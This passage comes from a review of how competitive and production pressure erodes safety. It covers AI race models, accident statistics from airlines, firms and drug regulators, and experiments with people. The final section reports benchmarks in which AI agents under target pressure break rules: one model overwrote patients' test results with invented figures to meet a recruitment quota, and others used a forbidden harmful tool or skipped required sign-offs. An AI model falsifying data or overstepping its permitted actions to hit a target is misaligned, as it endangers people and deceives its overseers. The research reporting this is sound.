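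Also measuring safety, and paying people for passing evaluations, can still lead them to neglect whatever the evaluations do not measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics expected to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a school in South Carolina caught a geography teacher giving pupils the answers to a statewide test to get a better performance rating. An AI developer that pays for evaluation results may likewise get models that pass the evaluations and staff who do not look for other problems.

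Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that an employer can weaken the reward for the measured task, give measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people, or forbid activities that compete for attention. For a developer, this could mean a safety team on fixed pay and a rule that no release goes ahead without its approval. Holmström (2016) looked back on this work in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, and stressed how much firms use instruments other than money. However, separating the tasks creates the divided knowledge that Vaughan called structural secrecy, and it fails if the safety team has no authority over the release.

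The theory also depends on the two tasks competing for the employee's effort. If doing one makes the other easier, a reward for the measured task increases both. A programmer who tidies code to ship faster may also remove bugs that could have caused an accident.

### Racing to the precipice

The loss from waiting was fixed in the testing example, but in a race it depends on how long everyone else waits. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analysed a race to build the first truly powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their report appeared in a journal in 2016, and economists who model AI races still cite it.

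There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team then receives:

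- 1 if its own AI comes first and works
- 1 − *e* if another team's AI comes first and works
- 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it

Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing to a rival. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the equilibrium is complete safety. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or the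 enmity between them rises, and it is higher when µ is high, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

In the next case, the teams have some information. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* with µ = 2, so a difference in skill can count for up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Probability of disaster | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
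|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is more dangerous when teams know more. A team that knows nothing has to choose a single safety level for all the positions it might be in. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a lower safety level when that capability is low. If everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. When the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ lower than the leader's. This is not worth the extra risk as long as the leader's safety level is no higher than Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can be sure of staying ahead only at a safety level of 0.3 or lower, and at 0.3 the chance of disaster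 is 70 percent.

Two of these results have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and µ is high, adding teams reduces the danger, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. When µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could prevent rivals from building trust.

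The model's scoring rule assumes that safety and speed conflict, since precautions always slow a team down and never improve its product. The model also assumes that each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, that the winner is not legally liable for a disaster, and that customers never leave. Its results show what would follow from these assumptions, but they are not evidence that the assumptions hold.

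### Later race models

Several models from 2025 and 2026 describe the race in more detail. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Giving each firm more money and computing power reduces the risk when there are few firms and increases it when there are many.

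*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions that produce self-defeating races the "suicide region". The risk of a catastrophe that hits everyone does not discourage any one firm from racing, but a large enough private liability does, because it falls only on the firm responsible. Sharing the prize also helps because it makes coming first worth less.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of developers' hurry comes from wanting to win and how much from external harm. In his main example, three competing developers go from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe. The contest for the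 prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's share falls to 44 percent.

These percentages are less informative than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing developers would devote half their computing power to making models more capable. He then set the strength of the contest to match that assumption, so it would also include the effect of anything else that makes developers hurry, such as overconfidence. The common rule also leaves out harm to everyone except the developers, so even 69 months could be too fast for the public.

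Another of Gan's results is easier to use because it depends less on the exact figures. If every developer had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety but could still choose its own speed, the risk would fall only from 75 percent to about 54 percent.

In these models, a firm that stops cannot rely on its rivals to stop too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

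The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. The firms cannot sustain a safe pace if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth they would give up by slowing down together. If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, the growth a firm would give up by slowing down alone, a safe pace is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, either can persist. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but if they are already racing, neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. A technology that is moderately dangerous to its makers may therefore produce a worse race than one that is extremely dangerous to them.

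Fudenberg and Koh also conclude, contrary to Armstrong and colleagues, that information about a rival's progress can make firms safer. They suppose that a firm can hide its newest model for some time before releasing it. The longer it can hide the model, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices, so in the middle range of hazard firms keep to the safe pace only if the delay is short. The two conclusions are compatible. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continually, and each holds back because it knows the other would see it speed up and respond.

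Today's developers release new models several times a year and can change their plans, so the assumption of continual choice seems more realistic for them. A last sprint towards a decisive advantage would be more like Armstrong's race. Gan adds that telling rivals how far ahead one is has a different effect from giving them the research itself. If every developer published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in his model they would all slow down to the pace of the common rule. In reality, developers publish late and keep much of their research private.

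### When competition makes AI safer

In these race models, customers have no reason to prefer the more careful firm. An early exception is *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), in which two teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose a careless team works twice as fast as a careful one. Against a careful rival, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of the half it would get by taking care. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the final prize, it still earns less on average than it would by taking care if the chance of being found out is above one in four.

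*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a market in which one developer supplies a language model to several competing operators, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The operators pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving wrong legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the operators and the developer can buy more safety training, which never makes the language model less useful.

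An operator that cuts its accident costs can sell more cheaply and take customers from its rivals. Taking these customers benefits the operator but not the industry as a whole, so operators spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. With five operators and a product similarity of 0.5 (on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that an operator gains about 2.3 times as much from lower accident costs as the industry does.

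An additional competitor does not necessarily make AI safer, because competition also reduces the operators' profits, and each operator spends less on safety as their number grows. The developer spends more, because each improvement to its model serves more operators, and with enough operators total spending on safety rises. But the developer may still spend too little. The operators would be willing to pay it more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee, so the developer receives only part of what its safety work is worth. Tsoy considers only everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

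Tsoy's conclusion differs from that of the race models mostly because the operators bear their own accident costs. In the first calculation's terms, competition has raised *L* as well as *R*. Suppose the rival's launch raises the cost of a week's delay to $100 million, but an accident would now cost the firm $6 billion because so many customers would switch to the rival. The firm would test for 3.6 weeks, longer than it did without a rival, and the risk would fall to 3.3 percent.

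*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews earlier economic work and reports that firms take less care when buyers know less about a product's safety. When similar products compete on safety, firms may take too much care in order to win each other's customers. In studies of real markets, higher liability sometimes had little or no effect on product safety, and competition sometimes reduced it.

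Competition can also make firms too slow. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms choose between releasing now and testing first. If both use similar technology, each can learn from the other's release whether its own product is safe. When testing is unreliable, each may wait for the other to take the risk, even though they would earn more in total by releasing together. When testing is reliable and coming first brings a large advantage, similar technology instead leads both to release too early, partly because each expects its rival's product to be safe if its own is.

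### Assumptions that facts could settle

The size of the reward for coming first matters most in the race models, and people disagree about how large it is. Choi and colleagues expect coming first to bring a lasting advantage, because users' data improves a model, good models help build better ones, and customers find it hard to switch. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals quickly copy AI knowledge and that AI products have few of the network effects that would keep a first mover dominant. Sales records could help settle this by showing how much of the market a developer keeps after a rival catches up. Beliefs also matter, because a developer that wrongly expects the winner to take everything will hurry just as much as one that is right.

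Researchers can also check who pays for accidents, using court awards, insurance claims and the number of customers who leave after an incident. These records are more informative about small accidents than large ones. A travel agency pays for its chatbot's bad advice, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe, so Tsoy's result could hold for everyday errors while the race models hold for disasters. The lawyer Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability after the fact inadequate, and in some respects perverse, for the most advanced AI. Ramakrishnan also points out that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

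Whether safety work delays a product or improves it probably depends on the kind of work. In Leveson and colleagues' model of NASA's Moon programme, early attention to safety improved the schedule, so the conflict largely disappeared. If half of the revenue lost in a week of testing comes back because the product is better, *R* falls from $50 million to $25 million, and the firm in the first example tests for 4.2 weeks. Reducing a chatbot's wrong answers will help to sell it, but a month spent checking whether it could help someone to build a biological weapon will do little for most buyers. Developers could use their own project records to compare the two kinds of work.

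Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. People chose the unsafe option more often when they had fallen behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. This fits Armstrong's finding that weak teams cut corners when they know they are weak, but it fits less well with his finding that leaders cut corners because a rival is close.

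A developer can estimate *k* for common faults by counting how many it finds each week. It cannot use past records to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, or how quickly testing reduces that chance, so it would have to guess. If it believes that *k* is 0.5 when the true figure is 0.1, the 2.8 weeks of testing in the first example leave a risk of 15 percent instead of the 5 percent it expected.

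## Statistical studies of pressure and accidents in older industries

Airlines, factories and drug regulators have long accident records, which AI developers lack. Researchers can use these records to test whether competing goals raise the accident rate, as the theories predict. They can compare organisations under more and less pressure, and sometimes the same organisation in different years.

Statistical studies need many accidents to detect an effect of pressure, because the effect may be small. Suppose a researcher compares two groups of firms that do the same amount of work, one of them under extra pressure. The table shows how many accidents the two groups must have in total for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in their accident rates, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. It assumes that the accidents are independent.

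| True increase in accidents under pressure | Accidents needed |
|---|---|
| 12% | about 2,450 |
| 50% | about 200 |
| 100% | about 75 |

American workplaces have more than 3.5 million injuries and illnesses a year, so statistical studies can detect even a small effect of pressure. Serious AI accidents are still too few and too different from one another for this kind of comparison.

### Earnings targets and injuries

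Stock-market analysts forecast how much profit per share a company will report. Falling short by a cent or two can hurt the share price, so managers whose company is close to the forecast have a strong reason to make up the difference.

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compares injury rates at firms that met the earnings forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents, with rates at firms that missed it or beat it by more. The study used more than 35,000 observations, each covering one workplace in one year, from 868 firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one worker in 24 was injured in the first group and one in 27 in the second, a difference of roughly 12 percent.

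The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. The link between pressure and injuries was stronger where unions were weak, where a firm's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims, and where the firm did little business with the government. This fits the formal models, in which pressure causes less harm when the firm itself pays for accidents.

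The main weakness is that Caskey and Ozel could not observe the managers' decisions, so they inferred pressure from how each firm's profit compared with the forecast. A firm that works its staff hard to fill a rush of orders might meet its forecast and have more injuries even if no manager had compromised safety for the sake of the forecast.

Even if pressure caused the whole difference, eight out of nine injuries in the firms that just met their forecasts would have happened anyway. Competing goals could still explain more than a ninth of injuries, because the other firms also wanted profit and had budgets to meet. The comparison measures only the extra effect of having a forecast within reach.

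Attention from investors can also make workplaces safer, since analysts can monitor a company as well as set targets for it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found that firms followed by more analysts had lower injury rates, and that their managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls.

### Firms short of money

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied firms that were short of money rather than firms close to a target. Debt leaves a firm with less cash for everything else because it has to pay interest and finds it harder to borrow more. Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American firms, giving them 43,721 yearly observations of individual workplaces. About 25,000 of these came from workplaces that appeared more than once, so they could compare the same workplace in different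 years.

When a firm's debt rose by an amount equal to 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation), its injury rate the next year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. For injuries that caused at least a day of missed work, the increase was 6.5 percent. Earlier debt predicted injuries but later debt did not, which suggests that the injuries had not caused the debt.

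Some other factor could have affected both firms' cash and their injury rates, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. A 2004 law let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. The credit crisis that began in 2007 hit firms whose loans happened to fall due at the time. Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses. Injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would cut a firm's injury rate by about 8 to 12 percent.

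None of these studies was a true experiment, and the oil test relied on 150 workplaces at 19 firms. Cohn and Wardlaw warn against treating the debt figures alone as strong evidence of causation. They also could not observe safety spending, the intermediate step, because companies do not generally track it, although safety specialists repeatedly told them that budgets were an obstacle.

An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the study was small, and that a firm can save money in ways that endanger workers without breaking a rule. Such savings would not show up in a count of violations.

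Lenders can add to the pressure. When a firm breaks a condition of its loan, its creditors gain more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting pressure to cut costs makes work less safe for ordinary employees. Managers can resist some of this pressure, however. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that workplaces were safer under chief executives with broadly transferable skills, partly because these executives reduced workloads. The difference was larger in firms that were short of finance or faced intense competition.

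A shortage of money forces managers to rank their goals, though it is not itself a competing goal. Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

### Drug approvals before a deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works under deadlines, even though it is not a profit-making organisation. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews, and in return the FDA is supposed to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit is six months for the most important new drugs. For other drugs it was originally twelve months, and later ten. If the FDA misses its targets, it risks losing tens of millions of dollars in funding for staff.

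Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) linked approvals just before these deadlines to later safety problems. FDA officials disputed the finding, and the three researchers published a correction. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) re-examined the question with a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They began by showing that the deadlines changed the timing of decisions. A priority drug still under review was eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the likelihood fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. There had been no such peak before the deadlines were introduced.

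They then compared 337 drugs. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 6.9 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Few drugs are withdrawn, so the first ratio can depend on a handful of cases.

Carpenter and colleagues explain the pattern along the lines of the multitask model. They argue that everyone notices a missed deadline immediately, but a poor decision is discovered years later, if at all. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the rush mainly affected the last stage of a review, when reviewers decide on the drug's label and the plans for managing its risks.

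FDA economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli rejected this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they reported that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. One alternative explanation might be that difficult drugs take longer to review, and so reach the deadline more often however careful the reviewers are. The FDA's interest in the answer does not make its economists wrong about the data.

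Better support for the general idea comes from dates unrelated to the FDA's rules. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had more adverse effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most. There is no obvious reason why difficult drugs would cluster before a holiday, so the difficulty of the drugs is a less likely explanation.

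Deadlines may still do more good than harm overall, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

### Airline profits

The best-known study of profit and accidents, Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), covers 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, or one standard deviation, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident record of the early 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

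The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. This counts against the explanation that some managers are good at both making money and keeping aircraft safe. The effect was strongest among small airlines, while the six largest showed no clear effect.

The study's weakness is its small sample of roughly 980 accidents, few of them fatal. Rose's basic estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though the estimates that compare each airline with itself over time meet it. Earlier studies with shorter records had found little connection between finances and accidents, but Rose thought they probably had too few accidents to detect one. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, repeated the analysis with more years of data and again reported an inverse relationship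 between profitability and accidents.

By contrast, Peter Madsen (2013) found that among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. BYU News reported that the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the goal (*BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*). Madsen did not think that managers were consciously cutting safety to meet the goal.

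Madsen's explanation draws on the behavioural theory of the firm, which holds that managers try to meet targets rather than constantly maximise profit. When an airline is near its target, a small saving on maintenance or training can decide whether it succeeds. An airline far above the target does not need the saving, and one far below would miss the target even with it. The same explanation fits the firms Caskey and Ozel studied, which just met their forecasts.

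### Why more profit does not always mean more safety

Madsen's result can explain why studies that fit a straight line to profit and accidents disagree. On his figures, an airline 20 percent above or below its profit goal is about 14 percent less likely to have an accident than one exactly on it. A straight line through those three points is flat, which would suggest that profit makes no difference. If most airlines in a sample were above their goals, the line would show accidents falling as profit rises, as Rose found.

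The two studies still conflict over airlines that are doing badly. Rose's estimates imply that airlines become more dangerous as their profits fall, while Madsen's imply that they become safer once they are far enough below their profit goal. The studies cover different decades and different airlines, which may account for part of the disagreement. Madsen also estimated each airline's goal from its recent performance, which is only a guess at what its managers were aiming for.

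Mining makes it easier to separate the effect of having more money from the effect of producing more valuable output. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines as world prices rose and fell. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also increases the revenue lost for each hour miners spend on safety instead of digging. Injuries and breaches of safety rules rose substantially when prices did. When a mine gained cash without any change in the value of its output, injuries fell.

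In the simple testing model, a price boom raises *R*, the cost of a week's delay, while extra cash lets the firm afford precautions it already wanted. An AI developer in a boom can pay for more safety researchers, but each week of testing also costs it more in lost sales. In the mines, the higher cost of delay usually had the stronger effect.

### Slow drift and rare disasters

All of these studies look for harm soon after the pressure, so they would miss the slow normalisation of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, reviewed 33 studies of that process in high-risk industries and identified production pressure as one factor, along with culture and the lack of bad consequences.

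The review shows that researchers have found the same kind of drift in many settings, not only in spaceflight. It cannot show how much production pressure adds to the accident rate, because it combines descriptions rather than measurements. Like Barkett and colleagues' case studies, it also cannot show how often such drift ends in an accident. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and hope later work will use primary data.

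The workplace studies have a different gap, because they mostly count ordinary injuries, whose leading causes are falls, overexertion and contact with objects. A firm can prevent many of these injuries with simple measures that would not stop a refinery from exploding, such as the four-mile-an-hour speed limit that the aluminium company Alcoa set for forklifts on one factory floor.

In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision not to replace a worn valve, made under pressure to cut costs. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had mistaken improving personal injury rates for a sign that its refineries were safe from such accidents.

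Frequent small failures and rare disasters may still have a common cause. Rose combined fatal and non-fatal accidents because she thought the same process produced both, and her estimate for fatal accidents alone was larger, though less precise. By Perrow's logic, making each of four independent faults 12 percent more likely would make an accident that needs all four 57 percent more likely. Nobody has measured this, and the 12 percent is Caskey and Ozel's figure for injuries, which include ones like sprained backs that don't combine with other faults to destroy a plant.

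The same gap could exist in AI. A developer can see its chatbot give fewer wrong answers every month and still learn little about whether a model might help someone attack a power grid.

### Whether the findings carry over to AI

Several of the conditions behind these findings also exist in AI. Developers work towards release dates, most of which they set themselves, so the holiday surges that Cohen and colleagues found may be a closer parallel than the FDA's legal deadlines. Developers must also satisfy investors, even if those investors care more about growth than earnings per share. And outsiders can see as little of the safety effort as they could in Cohn and Wardlaw's firms, because they cannot tell from the product whether an evaluation was run.

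AI developers lack much of what restrained the older industries. American employers covered by the federal safety law must log every injury that needs more than first aid and show the log to inspectors. Airlines answer to a regulator with detailed standards for maintenance and training. AI has few mature standards, no comparable count of injuries and, in most places, no inspections.

These differences suggest that pressure could do more harm in AI. Rose found the strongest effect among small airlines, and one of her explanations was that the regulator supervised large airlines more closely. Caskey and Ozel found the strongest effect where unions, insurers and government customers had the least influence. An AI developer with weak outside supervision, whose accidents mostly hurt strangers, is more like the firms for which each study found the strongest effect. Customers may not make up for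 weak supervision. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines seldom compete openly on safety, although it is arguably the most important quality they offer.

The effect could also be smaller in AI development, because developers may know less about how to prevent accidents. A factory manager with money to spend knows that better guards on machines will prevent injuries, but a developer with an extra month may not know which tests would reveal the most dangerous faults. If the tests find little, skipping them does little harm, and the main problem is ignorance rather than pressure.

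The older findings are therefore a better guide to the direction of the effect in AI than to its size. It is reasonable to expect more accidents from a developer that is close to a target or a deadline, but there is no basis for putting the increase at 7 or 12 percent.

Any attempt to measure the effect of pressure on safety must also account for differences in reporting. Because airline accidents are so rare, Rose studied incidents as well, meaning dangerous events that stopped short of an accident. Small airlines reported 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents for each extra percentage point of margin, which seemed to confirm the main result. But international flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because the regulator could less easily tell when an airline had failed to report one. Rose also warned that airlines that care about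 safety may report more of their incidents. Similarly, the AI developer that looks hardest for problems could report the most incidents.

Operators may be easier to study than developers. Hospitals and robotaxi firms work in fields where injuries are already counted, so researchers can calculate injury rates per patient or per mile. With enough operators, they could repeat Rose's comparison and see whether the same firm has more accidents after a financially bad year.

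## Controlled experiments with people and AI agents under pressure

In an experiment, researchers choose who comes under pressure, so when two otherwise similar groups behave differently, the pressure is the likely reason. Researchers can't put a random half of airlines under financial pressure and compare their crashes, so they have to use small, less realistic tasks in which nobody gets hurt.

### Lucky escapes

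In one experiment in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), participants judged a manager whose space mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. The manager had made the same decisions in every version. Participants rated the lucky manager much as they rated the successful one.

In another experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a storm might wreck it. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group read about earlier near misses. This made the drive feel less dangerous, so that group chose to drive more often even though its calculated risk was no lower.

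A run of successes is usually weaker evidence of safety than people think. Suppose engineers consider it equally likely that a fault destroys one mission in 20 or one in 100. The chance of ten safe missions in a row is 60 percent at the higher risk and 90 percent at the lower one, so after ten safe missions the engineers should be only 60 percent confident in the lower figure, up from 50. NASA's engineers faced this kind of problem before the *Challenger* launch, when the Shuttle kept returning safely with eroded seals.

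The rover experiment shows in the laboratory the false assurance that Barkett and colleagues describe in AI. People took more risk even without a schedule, a budget or senior managers, so false assurance can arise without production pressure. But the manager ratings suggest how the two might reinforce each other. In an organisation that judges managers by results, those who cut corners and get away with it will look as good as the careful ones, and will often finish sooner.

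A follow-up by Tinsley, Dillon and a colleague, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people underestimate the danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. *Interpreting near misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, reports that reassurance is much more common than caution. Spelling out in an incident report how close the disaster came takes very little effort and might therefore make people somewhat more careful.

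Participants in these experiments had nothing to lose. They also read a clear account of what had nearly gone wrong, whereas staff in a real organisation may never hear of a near miss because a colleague has hidden it. A single session cannot show whether reassurance builds up over years, as Vaughan thought it had at NASA.

### A staged AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han put people under competitive pressure in a race experiment. They recruited participants online, paired them up and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant ran a company developing a technology. In every round, safe development moved the company one step forward, while unsafe development moved it one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize, but the winner could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback grew with the share of unsafe rounds,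 up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, but people did not. The researchers found the effects of copying a rival and of falling behind only when they explored the data afterwards, so these effects are less certain than a confirmed prediction would be. The copying effect looks fairly solid, since the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind is fragile, because it narrowly reaches statistical significance in one version of the full analysis and misses it in the other.

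Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it cannot show whether competition made people less careful than they would have been developing the technology alone. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game also left out harm to others.

### Security that nobody asked for

An organisation can also neglect safety because nobody mentions it. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) asked 20 computer science students to write the part of a website that stores users' passwords. They told only some of the students that the storage had to be secure. None of the students who weren't told this made it secure, and they often explained afterwards that they would have done so for a real company.

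To check this excuse, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, hired 43 freelance programmers for a similar job. The researchers posed as a client who wanted to build a social networking site (The Register, 2019), so the freelancers did not know they were in a study. The researchers again asked only some of them to store passwords securely, and also paid some more than others.

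The freelancers behaved much like the students. They generally did not consider security unless the client brought it up, according to a summary in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021). Sophos News (2019) reported that only 15 of the 43 used salting, which adds random data to each password to make it harder for a thief to crack. Higher pay did not help much, according to Boing Boing's *Front-line programmers default to insecure practices* (2019). This makes sense, because a bigger fee gives a programmer no reason to work on something the client has not asked for and cannot easily check.

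However, asking developers for security did not give them the skill to provide it. Sixteen or seventeen of the freelancers copied code from the internet, which could have been outdated or buggy. The 2021 study found that some developers stored passwords insecurely while believing they were following best practice. Managers who want safety have to ask for it, but they also need people who know how to achieve it.

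The freelancers worked alone on a small job, with no security team or colleague to check their code. The 43 participants were split by both pay and instructions, leaving only about 11 in each group, so a modest effect of pay could have gone unnoticed. Nobody varied the deadline. The experiments therefore show what happens to an unstated goal, but provide little evidence about what happens when someone forcefully states a competing goal.

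### AI agents with targets to meet

Researchers can use AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with software tools, to study that second case thousands of times. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 workplace tasks in which honest work falls short of a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible people a day. The database holds 55 patients, but 25 of them have a test result just above the cut-off for eligibility. One model, Minimax-M2.7, treated these results as probable typing errors, overwrote all 25 with invented figures and met the quota.

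A May 2026 version of the benchmark covers 12 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, while xAI's Grok 4.20 broke rules in 62.8 percent of its runs. Each task had two wordings, one that stated the target and one that told the agent to make sure it met the target. On average, the models broke rules in 29 percent of runs with the milder wording and 33 percent with the stronger one. Both wordings include the target, so the difference does not measure the effect of the target itself.

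In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models with and without pressure in 979 scenarios about dangerous fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. The models had two tools in each scenario. The safe tool always returned an error. The other would have completed the task, but the researchers told the models not to use it and explained the harm it would do. To apply pressure, they sent up to 12 increasingly insistent messages about, for example, a deadline, lost revenue or the agent's possible replacement. On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and 46.9 percent with it.

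Part of that rise may have nothing to do with pressure, because each message also gave the agent another opportunity to use the forbidden tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash used it in 3.7 percent of scenarios before any message arrived. If its probability of using the tool in a given scenario had stayed the same through all 13 rounds, the total could not have exceeded 39 percent. It reached 78 percent, so the messages or the repeated errors must have changed the agent's behaviour. GPT-4o went from 4.7 to 46.1 percent, which the extra opportunities alone could just about explain.

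*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 97 office tasks that an agent could not complete in full without breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still needed a second signature. Each model attempted every task with and without an instruction to see it through to the end. In the runs with the instruction, the software also told the agent to keep going whenever it stopped early. When the rule was in an internal document, the violation rate was 43.6 percent in those runs, compared with 32.2 percent in the runs without the instruction.

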